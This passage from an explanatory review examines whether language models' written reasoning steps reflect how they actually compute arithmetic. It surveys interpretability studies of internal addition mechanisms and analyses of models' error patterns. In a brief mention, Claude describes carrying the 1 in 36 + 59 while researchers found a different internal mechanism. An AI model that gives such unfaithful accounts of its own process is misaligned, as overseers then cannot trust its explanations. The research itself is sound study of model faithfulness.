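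*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) made this objection with data from three families of open models. On multiple-choice questions, weak models often give the same answer twice because they favour one letter, such as A. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the share of identical answers by how often a model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. Accuracy explained almost none of the variation in the measure before the correction (R² = 0.025) and about three quarters of it afterwards (R² = 0.74).

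That correlation comes from the multiple-choice questions, because additions have no answer letters to shuffle. Bentham and colleagues repeated the addition tasks with Llama 2, using 2,000 problems for each combination of operand count and length. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answers most often for both two-digit and three-digit operands. If Lanham and colleagues are right, the turning point should come at a smaller model for the easier sums. With only three model sizes to compare, the test could easily have missed such a shift.

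Even when a model doesn't need to write out the steps, they may describe its method correctly. Bentham and colleagues suggest that a capable model may hold the content of the steps in its weights and use it without writing it down. Bai and colleagues studied a small network that multiplies four-digit numbers by roughly the column method without writing any steps, so this is possible in principle. If such a network also wrote out the columns, its answers would be the same as without them, and its explanation would be accurate.

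### Changing the steps to see if the answer follows

The second part of the argument, that unneeded steps have no effect, needs a different kind of test, in which researchers interfere with the steps and check whether the answer changes.

When Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off early on multiple-choice questions, the final answer changed more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems but less than 10% of the time on grade-school science questions, which the model could mostly answer without steps. They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether the model benefits merely from having more tokens, and so more forward passes, before it answers. The dots didn't raise accuracy on any of the tasks, so where written steps did help, they helped because of their content.

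Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran a more precise test by training Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to write out long multiplication digit by digit. The model was nearly perfect when it wrote out the steps. Versions trained to answer directly began to struggle at three-digit operands and failed completely on longer ones. Removing the words from the working and leaving only numbers and symbols did not reduce accuracy, so the model needed the intermediate results but not the explanation around them.

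Zhu and colleagues then picked one intermediate result in a four-digit multiplication, replaced it with a random number, and let the model continue. They counted a success when the final answer was exactly the one that followed from the altered number. In the working for 8,493 × 7 = 59,451, for example, they changed a carry from 2 to 4, and the model used the false carry and wrote 59,471.

The edits often worked, but some had no effect. Zhu and colleagues call the largest group of these failures shortcut errors, in which the model skips the digit-by-digit work when one factor is 0 or 1. In the working for 7,967 × 1,000, they changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit in the working changed accordingly, but the model still wrote the correct partial product, apparently by copying 7,967. This shortcut is valid because the digit is 1, and the model took it while writing out the full method.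 A reader could not tell from the working that those lines had no effect on the partial product.

So a solution can contain some steps that determine the answer and others that don't. But Zhu and colleagues' model couldn't do these products without steps, so it had to rely on them. The argument about unneeded steps concerns problems that a model can solve with or without steps, and Dalton's study of Olmo-3 includes some.

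### Olmo-3 at three stages of training

Dalton tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Its developers published a copy after each stage of its later training. The SFT model came after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example responses. The DPO model then went through direct preference optimization, and the final model also went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that an automatic check found correct.

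Each model added 128 pairs each of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. It did every sum twice, once when told to give only the answer and once when told to reason step by step, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Dalton compared accuracy on the sums where the model finished both responses.

| Model | Sums compared | Answer only (%) | With steps (%) | Wrong → right with steps | Right → wrong with steps |
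|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 383 | 79.1 | 84.1 | 58 | 39 |
| DPO | 312 | 83.3 | 80.8 | 32 | 40 |
| Final | 291 | 86.9 | 93.1 | 32 | 14 |

The final model gained 6.2 points and the SFT model gained 5.0. Only the final model's gain is statistically significant, but the gains are close enough that the SFT model may benefit too. On the 290 sums that both models finished under both prompts, the final model gained 6.2 points and the SFT model gained 2.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

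These figures also show that the same-answer measure is a poor guide to whether writing steps helps a model. The final model had the clearest benefit from writing steps, but it was right both with and without them on 239 of its 291 sums, so at least 82% of its answers were the same either way. By the argument above, the steps contributed nothing to those answers.

Some of the two-digit sums may not have required any calculation. Dalton searched the public data from these training stages and found 76 of the 98 different two-digit sums, but only one of the four-digit sums (9,999 + 1) and none of the six-digit ones.

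### The answers that never came

Excluding unfinished responses matters most for the final model and the longest numbers. The comparison includes all 128 of the final model's two-digit sums, 100 of its four-digit sums and only 63 of its six-digit sums. For the SFT model, it excludes one six-digit sum. Dalton notes that the final model sometimes failed to stop even with a very large token limit, because its output degenerated and made no progress.

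The missing sums are probably not a random sample. On a separate set of six-digit sums, balanced by number of carries, the final model finished only 33 of 128 worked solutions. Half of the main set consists of specially constructed sums, including some with no carries, and there it finished about twice as many. The model seems to leave some kinds of sum unfinished more often than others, so its 93.1% may not apply to six-digit addition in general.

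Dalton deliberately excludes these unfinished responses to study the reasoning in solutions that finish. Someone who just wants the sum would count a missing answer as a failure, which could reverse the result. The final model got 271 sums right with steps and 253 without, not counting any it solved without steps among the 93 excluded sums. If all 93 were excluded because the worked solution never ended, the model would have more correct answers without steps if it got at least 19 of them right that way. This seems likely, because its accuracy on six-digit sums was 73% across all finished responses, with and without steps.

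The 6.2 points therefore measure the benefit of steps that reach an answer, rather than the benefit of asking this model for steps. A higher token limit would recover some of the loss, because the final model was still getting more answers right as the limit approached 2,048, especially on longer numbers.

### Steps from another model

Dalton next had each model answer after reading another model's steps, to separate the ability to write good steps from the ability to use them. On 77 four- and six-digit sums for which all three models had written usable solutions, the final model's steps led to higher accuracy than the others' steps, whichever model read them. Given the same steps, all three models did about equally well. The later training seems to have improved the steps the model writes more than its ability to use steps it reads.

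In another experiment, Dalton used 100 sums that the models could nearly always solve without steps, 64 with two-digit operands and 36 with four-digit operands. Dalton gave the SFT and final models either their own steps or each other's. The models answered once with the steps cut off at two thirds of their length and once with all the steps up to the stated answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

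| Answering model | Steps written by | No steps | Two thirds of the steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 99 | 19 | 89 |
| SFT | Final | 99 | 22 | 96 |
| Final | SFT | 98 | 20 | 91 |
| Final | Final | 98 | 17 | 95 |

The model did not ignore steps it didn't need, since every figure in the table would then be close to 99. Its accuracy collapsed when the working broke off partway, probably because unfinished working draws the model towards intermediate numbers. When it was given all the steps, its accuracy was close to that of the model that wrote them. The SFT model's solutions had ended in the right answer on 90 of the 100 sums and the final model's on 97.

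The clearest cases are ten sums that both models got right without steps but the SFT model got wrong in its written solution. After reading the wrong solution, the SFT model repeated its wrong answer all ten times. The final model repeated it seven times and gave the right answer three times. The steps usually determined the answer even though neither model needed them, so the second part of the argument fails.

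This still doesn't show that the models calculated from the steps. By the end of a solution, most of the digits have been written, and a model could copy them into an answer. Copying would produce the close match between the readers' accuracy and the writers'. Dalton leaves open whether the models calculate from the steps, check against them or extract an answer.

### Hiding the carries

To see which steps matter, Dalton blocked the models' attention to particular statements in their solutions. Dalton first kept the original solution fixed and measured how much the blocking changed the model's predictions for later tokens. Blocking statements that apply a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", changed the predictions more in the DPO and final models than in the SFT model. Blocking formatting or a restatement of the problem made little difference in any of the models.

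A model's steps can strongly affect its predictions without making them more accurate. The DPO model was about as sensitive to carry statements as the final model, but steps didn't improve its accuracy. In subtraction, which uses borrowing instead of carrying, the difference between the models was smaller.

Dalton then let the models write their own continuations on four-digit sums with a statement hidden. Hiding only the statement that applies a carry lowered accuracy little more than hiding a random one. The model can still get the carry from the line before, which usually reads something like "write 2, carry 1". When Dalton hid both lines, accuracy fell much further.

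| Model | Nothing hidden (%) | Random pair hidden (%) | Both carry statements hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.9 | 89.3 | 57.1 |
| DPO | 78.6 | 71.4 | 60.7 |
| Final | 92.9 | 78.6 | 53.6 |

Dalton describes a set of 51 sums, but every percentage here is a multiple of 1/28, so the figures probably come from only 28 sums. Hiding the pair also changed digits in other columns and made the DPO and final models less likely to finish, so the loss of the carry can't explain the whole drop. But hiding a random pair of statements caused a smaller drop in all three models. This is fairly good evidence that the models use written carries while they work, since they wouldn't need them just to copy the finished digits at the end.

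It also differs from Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59. Claude described carrying the 1, but researchers had found a different mechanism. Claude gave that account after answering, so the account could not have affected the answer.

### Carries that can be read but not changed

A model that writes "carry 1" may also represent the carry internally. Dalton looked for this representation with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact, such as whether a column receives a carry, from the activity at one point in the network.

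At the end of the prompt, the probes detected an incoming carry with 71% accuracy in the SFT model and 74% in the final model, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. Two thirds of the way through the written steps, they scored 57% and 61%, little or no better than guessing. They couldn't predict the digits of the answer at either point. Both models therefore hold some information about carries before they start writing, but a simple probe recovers it only imperfectly, and the later training didn't make it noticeably easier to recover.

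A carry may be readable inside the network even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model does, Dalton tried to change the carry inside the network and see whether the digit that depends on it changed too. In 4,328 + 2,145 = 6,473, the ones column sends a carry to the tens. If the network relied on an internal record of that carry, erasing it should turn the 7 into a 6 and leave the other digits alone, giving 6,463.

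None of three methods did this reliably. Pushing the activity along the direction the probe had found had no more effect than pushing it in a random direction. A second method learned which part of the activity to swap between two sums with opposite carries. On 64 new pairs, it produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in the SFT model and 12.5% in the final model. The third method copied the activity from one sum to another at the eight tokens just before the column's calculation, and never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts.

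The network may still have a usable record of the carry despite these failures. The record could be spread over more tokens and layers than the methods reached, or take a form that they can't isolate. The two methods that made their changes in the middle of the working may also have failed for a simpler reason. After the method alters the carry inside the network, the model can read it again from the text if an earlier line contains "carry 1".

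## What the model computes inside when it answers at once

A model that answers directly has to do the arithmetic inside the network. In this section, "shortcut" can mean either the direct answer, which researchers want to explain, or internal heuristics, which are one possible explanation.

### Recall, heuristics or an algorithm

A network that answers 226 − 68 with 158 might recall a stored answer, follow an algorithm that works for any numbers, or combine many heuristics.

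These explanations make different predictions for longer numbers. Recall should fail almost at once, because the number of possible pairs grows so quickly. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, 81 million of four-digit numbers and about 8 × 10¹⁵ of eight-digit numbers, far more than any training text could contain.

Heuristics should keep working on longer numbers, but they have to become more precise as the numbers grow. If a network always gets the last digit of a sum right and estimates the rest, the estimate must be off by less than 5 to give the correct answer. That allows an error of about one part in 19 for a sum of 95, but only about one part in 19 million for a sum of 95 million.

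An algorithm should keep working as numbers get longer, but only as far as the network can carry it out. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a method that used one layer per column would fail once there were more columns than layers. Small errors inside the network could also spoil a long calculation. A model may therefore be using an algorithm even if it fails on long numbers. Success on short numbers isn't proof of an algorithm either. To learn more, researchers have to measure what happens inside the network and interfere with it.

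### Two paths for 36 + 59

Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They trained a second set of components, called features, to imitate the network's processing in a form that is easier to interpret, then traced which features activated which others. To find out what a feature responds to, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 through the model and plotted which sums activated the feature.

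On one path, features for the operands' approximate sizes activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for an operand ending in 6 and an operand ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for a sum ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

The feature for "6 and 9" works like an entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums. The network needs an intermediate step like this because a feature can't detect a sum directly. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 use the same four inputs as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the two pairs of totals add up to the same amount. If the feature is active for both sums that make 5, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, which make 4 and 6.

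The researchers tested the two paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for an operand ending in 6, the model answered 98. The size path still supplied the 9, and the 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the size features left the last-digit path intact. These results support the idea of separate paths, but the explanation is incomplete, because the model answered 91 when the researchers suppressed the feature for an operand ending in 9, although 6 + 6 ends in 2.

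The model also uses the same table entry outside ordinary sums. In one citation, it had to predict the year in which a journal published volume 36. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 and 9" with the one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998. A stored answer to "36 + 59" would not explain this, because that sum does not appear in the citation.

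### Rules in single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons, the smallest units of a network, in the open models Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems in which each operand and result fit in one token. In Llama3-8B, that meant numbers up to 1,000.

The researchers first used activation patching to find which parts of the network matter for the answer. They ran a problem such as 21 + 17 and saved the network's activity. Then they ran 226 − 68, replaced one component's activity with the saved version, and measured how far the answer shifted. A large shift means the component matters.

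Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads copy information about the operands and the operator to the end of the text, where the answer begins. The MLPs in each layer, which process each position separately, do most of the remaining computation. In Llama3-8B, a probe could recover the answer only from about halfway through the network onwards.

In that second half, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce the right answers. The researchers counted a neuron as a heuristic if the problems that most activated it overlapped by more than 60% with a simple category, such as "the first operand is even". By this test, 91% of the most important neurons were heuristics.

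The researchers then switched off all the neurons in one category. On problems that fit the category, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. On other problems it fell less. The models still got most answers right because other rules favoured the same number, whereas column addition without carrying would fail on every sum that needs a carry.

Switching off several kinds of heuristic that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these heuristic neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the researchers tested. They also found no sign that the model used a different method early in training and later replaced it with heuristics.

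The problems Llama3-8B got wrong matched more heuristic neurons than the ones it got right, so its failures weren't due to a lack of rules. But together, the matching neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less on the problems it got wrong.

The categories are based on patterns that people can recognise, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they could miss structure people don't think to look for. They also note that models with single-digit tokens might work differently.

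### Numbers as waves

Other researchers have found more order by looking for patterns that many neurons share. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, after training it further on sums of numbers up to 260. The model got 99.7% of new sums right. The researchers converted the activity at each of its 48 layers into a provisional answer. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was often within 10 of the right one but seldom exact.

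To see how the network gets from there to the exact sum, they used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into regular waves. Here the pattern is the score that a component gives to each possible answer from 0 to 520. A wave that repeats every two numbers can raise the scores of all even numbers, one that repeats every ten can raise those of all numbers ending in 8, and a very long wave raises the scores across a broad range. For 15 + 93, five waves added together were enough to produce a peak at 108.

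Zhou and colleagues then removed either the slow waves or the fast ones, which repeat at least once every ten numbers or so. The table gives accuracy in percent after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Fast | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the answers had the right last digit but the wrong size, with errors such as 10, 50 or 100. Removing fast waves from attention instead made the last digit wrong, but the answers were off by less than 6, so their size was about right. This is strong evidence that the network handles size and last digit separately, as Claude appears to.

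Zhou and colleagues attribute the answer's size mainly to the MLPs and its last digit mainly to attention. The MLPs must also hold a good deal of last-digit information, though. Removing fast waves from the MLPs alone barely lowers accuracy, while doing so after removing them from attention lowers it by another 51 points.

The fast waves seem to come from general training on text. A GPT-2-XL model trained from random weights on addition alone had no such waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

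### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined size and waves into a single shape. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, the network represents a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase. For a number a, the representation consists of nine values:

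- a itself, for the line;
- cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, for the circles.

Adding two numbers then means adding angles, as on a clock face, and researchers call this the Clock algorithm. On the circle for 10, each step of 1 is 36°, so the number 36 shares the position of 6, at 216°, and 59 shares the position of 9, at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one and a half turns and ends at 180°, the position of 5. On the circle for 100, each step of 1 is 3.6°, so 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. These add up to 342°, the position of 95.

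Using the circle for 100 alone, the network would have to be accurate to within 1.8° to separate 95 from 94 and 96. If the circle for 10 supplies the last digit, both circles can be off by almost 18°. An error of that size on the circle for 100 shifts the result by less than 5, and within that range only 95 ends in 5.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tried adding without circles, by fitting a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 and adding positions along it. The line fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but for sums below 100 it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

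To check that the network uses the helix, the researchers changed one operand, then replaced the network's activity for that operand with the original number's position on the helix. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score 86% as much as restoring the original activity in full. The figure was 73% when they used the nine directions in which the activity varied most, and 37% when they used a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no such effect.

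In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the operands' helices to the end of the text. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the middle stage adds the angles, though they suspect it uses an identity such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This leaves a serious gap in the case that the model uses an algorithm, because the middle stage performs the addition.

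The account also fits some models and tasks better than others. The sum's helix explained less of the behaviour of Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models at 98%, so this model probably uses other methods too. On the only multiplication task, multiplying an even number by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation.

Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that Fourier features are only part of a larger collection of rules. They also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the disagreement is partly about how to describe the same networks. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 looks like a heuristic on its own, but like part of a circle when examined with its neighbours. However, some features in Claude respond to sums that start with particular digits, and waves and circles describe these features poorly.

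### Longer numbers and the carry

None of these studies used numbers above about 1,000, and the methods they found may not work for much larger numbers. GPT-J's representations change abruptly at 100, which Kantamneni and Tegmark give as a reason for focusing on two-digit addition.

At each digit of a long sum, a model with single-digit tokens must add the operands' digits in that column, which a memorised table could do, and anticipate the carry from columns it hasn't written yet, which is harder. Some models with larger tokens may face a similar task, since Bolton and colleagues cite research that found separate circuits for the ones, tens and hundreds even in models that store a three-digit number as one token.

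Baeumel and colleagues propose that models look only one column ahead to predict the carry. With two operands, that is usually enough. If the digits in the next column add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there isn't. The carry is uncertain only when they add up to 9, as in 147 + 255, where the tens digits are 4 and 5. With random digits, this happens in 10% of columns.

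With three operands, the carry into that next column can be 0, 1 or 2. Totals of 8, 9, 18 and 19 then don't determine the carry out of the column, and 20% of columns have one of these totals. With four operands, 30% of columns are ambiguous in this way. A model that looks one column ahead should therefore be less accurate when adding several numbers than when adding two, which is what Baeumel and colleagues set out to explain.

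The rule also predicts that accuracy falls as the numbers get longer. Suppose the model guesses at random whenever the next column adds up to 9. Of all the carries where this could happen, it would get about 5% wrong. A sum of two-digit numbers has one such carry and a sum of ten-digit numbers has nine, so accuracy would fall from 95% to 0.95⁹, or about 63%, even though the model uses the same method at both lengths.

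### A carry that is a matter of degree

*The Shape of Addition* treats the anticipated carry as a continuous quantity. In its main test, Qwen3-4B, which represents each digit as a separate token, had to solve 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and output only the answer to each. The researchers examined the model's internal activity as it produced each digit, stopping at the first wrong one.

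Take 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, and consider the hundreds digit. The parts of the numbers to its right add up to 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, and dividing by 100 gives 1.51. The study calls this the carry potential. Rounding it down gives the carry, 1. The hundreds digits of the operands add up to 5, so the answer's hundreds digit is 6. In general, the carry potential is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the operands' digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. In the example, r₁ = 14 and r₂ = 11, which gives 1.4 + 0.11.

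According to the study, the network estimates Φ with some random error and rounds the estimate down. At 1.51, even a fairly large error leaves the carry at 1. If 184 replaces 136, the sum is 699 and Φ is 1.99. An upward error of 0.01 then changes the carry to 2, and the model writes 7 as the hundreds digit instead of 6.

If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, then

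P(wrong carry) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. For Qwen3-4B, the best fit was σ ≈ 0.05. This implies that the carry is wrong 42% of the time at Φ = 1.99, 16% at 1.95, 2% at 1.90 and practically never at 1.51. The curve fits the observed rates of off-by-one errors fairly well (R² = 0.80).

The fitted noise also indicates the range of the model's lookahead. With three operands, the second column to the right adds at most 0.27 to Φ. The third adds at most 0.027, about half of σ, so it rarely affects the result in a predictable way. The lookahead is therefore about two columns in effect, a little further than Baeumel and colleagues' rule allows. The noise rose to 0.12 with four operands and 0.25 with five, so more operands should shorten this range.

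In this account, longer numbers give the model more carries to get wrong, even if each carry is no harder to estimate. The study suggests that the noise also rises with length, but its evidence is limited because the larger Qwen3-8B had about the same noise on 12-digit numbers as Qwen3-4B had on 10-digit ones.

The researchers also trained probes to recover the column sum and the carry potential from the final layer, and used them to recalculate each digit. They got 96.0% of digits right with the probe's column sum and the true carry, compared with 90.5% with the true column sum and the probe's carry. The model itself got 86.3% right. This suggests that the carry is the weak point, although it may just be harder for a probe to recover.

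In a further test, they pushed the final layer's activity towards a higher or lower carry. Correcting two borderline mistakes took smaller pushes than changing two secure answers. This is only weak evidence of how earlier layers work out the carry, because the final layer's activity determines the next digit almost directly, so pushing it towards another digit is bound to change the output eventually. Dalton's attempts to change a carry deeper inside Olmo-3 mostly failed.

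So far, the account covers only addition, and Bolton and colleagues found that it did not fit errors in multiplication.

### Does the method change with length?

A model may use different methods for numbers of different lengths. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Gemini 2.5 Pro does this, based on its accuracy on additions of different lengths. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, looked for such switches inside Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. They tested all 64 combinations of operand lengths from one to eight digits, with two solved examples in each prompt.

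For each combination, they patched one attention head at a time and measured how much each patch helped restore the right answer. When they compared the resulting maps of influential heads, the combinations fell into three groups: operands of equal length, pairs in which one operand has a single digit, and the rest. For equal lengths, most of the influential heads were in layers 14 to 17. For pairs with a single-digit operand, they were concentrated in early and late layers and differed depending on whether the longer number came first. For the remaining combinations, they were spread through the network and included many heads from the other two groups.

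A special method for single-digit operands would make sense, because adding 6 to 48,213,907 mostly means copying digits. The model's accuracy also fell more slowly on such problems as the other operand got longer.

The evidence for a switch as both operands grow is weaker. Sun and colleagues give four-digit and eight-digit addition as their example of two tasks the model solves in substantially different ways. But sums of two four-digit numbers and of two eight-digit numbers both belong to the equal-length group, and the researchers report that the method is generally stable within a group. The one exception they describe is adding two single digits, where they think the model may recall the answer. Their results suggest that the method depends more on whether the operands have the same length than on how long they are.

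Even that may overstate the change. Gemma has a token for each digit, so the distance between digits in the same column changes when the operands differ in length. The network might need other heads to line up those digits but still add them in the same way. Sun and colleagues also patched only attention heads, whereas Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the MLPs do most of the arithmetic.

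### Do models really compute the answer?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models do arithmetic with neither robust algorithms nor memorisation. Their evidence could also be used to argue that a model which answers directly doesn't really compute. In this argument, computing a sum means carrying out a procedure that gives the right answer for any operands. The parts of the network that produce a direct answer are partial rules, each of which applies to some problems and leaves many answers possible. The argument also depends on the assumption that a collection of partial rules can't amount to such a procedure.

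The claim about partial rules has good support. Switching off neurons in one category reduces accuracy most on problems in that category, and switching off several categories at once can make the model fail completely. But almost any calculation consists of partial rules when examined part by part. An electronic adder, for example, is made of logic gates that each respond to a small pattern, such as two inputs that are both 1. No single gate determines the sum, yet the adder follows an exact procedure. Finding partial rules in single neurons therefore doesn't show that the network as a whole lacks an algorithm.

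Partial rules can combine into an exact procedure. If a network always gets the last digit right and its estimate of the sum is always off by less than 5, it gets every sum right, though neither part is enough alone. The circles for 10 and 100 combine in the same way.

The interventions give mixed evidence on whether real networks meet those conditions. When Zhou and colleagues removed either the size or the last digit, they got the kind of error they expected, and Anthropic's researchers changed 1995 to 1998 by replacing one table entry with another. These results favour an organised procedure whose parts have specific functions. But suppressing a single feature changed 95 to 91, although the simple account predicted 92, and GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. Its parts may be organised like an algorithm, but they are not reliable enough to give exact results every time.

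The definition of computing is also very demanding. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display would fail it because it can't add all numbers, yet most people would say it computes. If an exact procedure only has to work within some range, GPT-2-XL comes close to having one for numbers up to 260, where it gets 99.7% of new sums right.

The argument that approximate parts can combine into an exact answer is much less convincing for long numbers. An estimate of a two-digit sum can be off by several units without making the answer wrong, because the last digit corrects it. In the account that *The Shape of Addition* gives, nothing similar corrects the carry. For the first digit of 44,444 + 55,555, the carry potential is 0.9999, and adding 1 to either operand makes it exactly 1. A network with noise of 0.05 can't distinguish these values, so it would have to guess whether the answer starts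 with 9 or 10. Any procedure that relies on such an estimate will fail on some sums, even if it does well on average.

More training may remove some of this imprecision. *The Shape of Addition* also examined networks trained only on addition. A partly trained one made errors near whole-number carry potentials, as Qwen3-4B did. In a fully trained one, the internal states for different digits formed more separate clusters, without the continuous bridges between them where the borderline errors occur.

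## What wrong answers reveal about the method

A wrong answer can be better evidence of how a model calculated than a right one, because sound methods all give the same right answer but tend to produce different errors. In this section, "shortcut" means an internal heuristic, such as a rule for finding the last digit or the rough size of a product.

Here are five invented wrong answers to 4,386 × 2,757 = 12,092,202, each with a mistake that would produce it.

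| Wrong answer | Off by | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 12,320,000 | +227,798 | rounding to 4,400 × 2,800 |
| 12,092,162 | −40 | losing the carry of 4 out of the ones column |
| 11,894,832 | −197,370 | writing the partial product 219,300 one place too far right, as 21,930 |
| 13,332,852 | +1,240,650 | reading 4,386 as 4,836 |
| 12,457,382 | +365,180 | guessing the middle digits between a correct 12 and a correct final 2 |

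A single wrong answer is rarely enough to identify the mistake. If a model writes 12,092,302 instead of 12,092,202, it may have carried 10 into the hundreds column instead of 9, added that column wrongly, or written a wrong digit in the final answer. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many problems.

Research on schoolchildren set a strict standard for inferring a method from wrong answers. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) call a child's errors systematic only if a faulty procedure, or "bug", produces them. The bug has to predict which problems on a test the child will get wrong and which digits the child will write. In an example from *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), a pupil adds 328 and 917 and gets 1,345 instead of 1,245. The pupil carries 1 from the ones column, adds it in the tens column, and then adds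 it again in the hundreds column. The same bug explains the pupil's other answers.

Many errors that children make don't fit any known bug. Orey and Burton (1992) report in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that computer programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed on about half of the children. Findings about language models are limited too, because they mostly predict where an error is likely and seldom predict the exact wrong answer.

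### Shifted numbers in long additions

Bie and colleagues ran the largest study of errors in addition. They gave each model 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 in total, with both operands the same length. Accuracy fell well below 100% in every model without code, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The decline wasn't steady, and models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could execute code, made some mistakes when it didn't run any or copied the result wrongly.

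Two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

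The other kind, which the researchers call a close carry error, involves a column that totals 9 or 10, including any carry into it. Of these two totals, only 10 should send a carry to the left. Answering 302 to 147 + 255 = 402 misses the carry from the tens column, which totals 10. Answering 499 to 147 + 252 = 399 adds a carry, although the tens column totals only 9. The researchers looked only at the first wrong digit from the left. A random wrong digit there would meet the definition only about 2% of the time, so chance explains few of these cases.

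| Model | Errors of either kind (%) | Digits per token | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4 | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9 | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9 | up to 3 | no consistent direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4 | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6 | 1 | 1 place |

Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were mostly misalignments. Some models also produced runaway answers, at least 50% longer than the true sum and occasionally thousands of digits long.

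A misalignment usually makes most of the digits wrong, while a close carry error leaves most of them correct. Across all the models, 8,081 answers fitted only misalignment, 9,347 fitted only a close carry error, and just 543 fitted both.

A reasoning model such as GPT-5 may make these errors by lining the numbers up wrongly in its hidden reasoning, so they don't necessarily mean that it answered without working through the steps.

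### Tokens and misalignment

In every model except GPT-5, the most common shift is one token, which is three digits for Claude and GPT-4o and one digit for the Gemini and Gemma models. The models seem to misalign the two numbers by one token.

GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. A 75-digit number fills 25 of its three-digit tokens exactly, while a 76-digit number leaves a single digit in the last token. Bie and colleagues found that misalignment errors followed the same three-digit cycle in GPT-4o and Claude, but not in the models with single-digit tokens.

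Tokens that hold different numbers of digits seem to make misalignment more likely, but they can't be its only cause, because the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall. The researchers suggest that longer tokens may help by giving the model fewer pieces to line up, and that a short token at the end reduces this benefit.

An older experiment shows how precisely tokens can determine where an error occurs. Singh and Strouse tested a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers. When the numbers had no commas and the sum had more digits than either operand, the model got 8.25% right. Nearly all of its wrong answers to these problems had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong.

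Their example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 suggests why the fourth digit is hard. The operands begin with the groups 830 and 352, which add up to 1,182, or 1,183 with the carry from the next groups. The answer's first token holds only the first three digits, 118, so the 3 goes into the next token, 315, with two digits from the operands' second groups.

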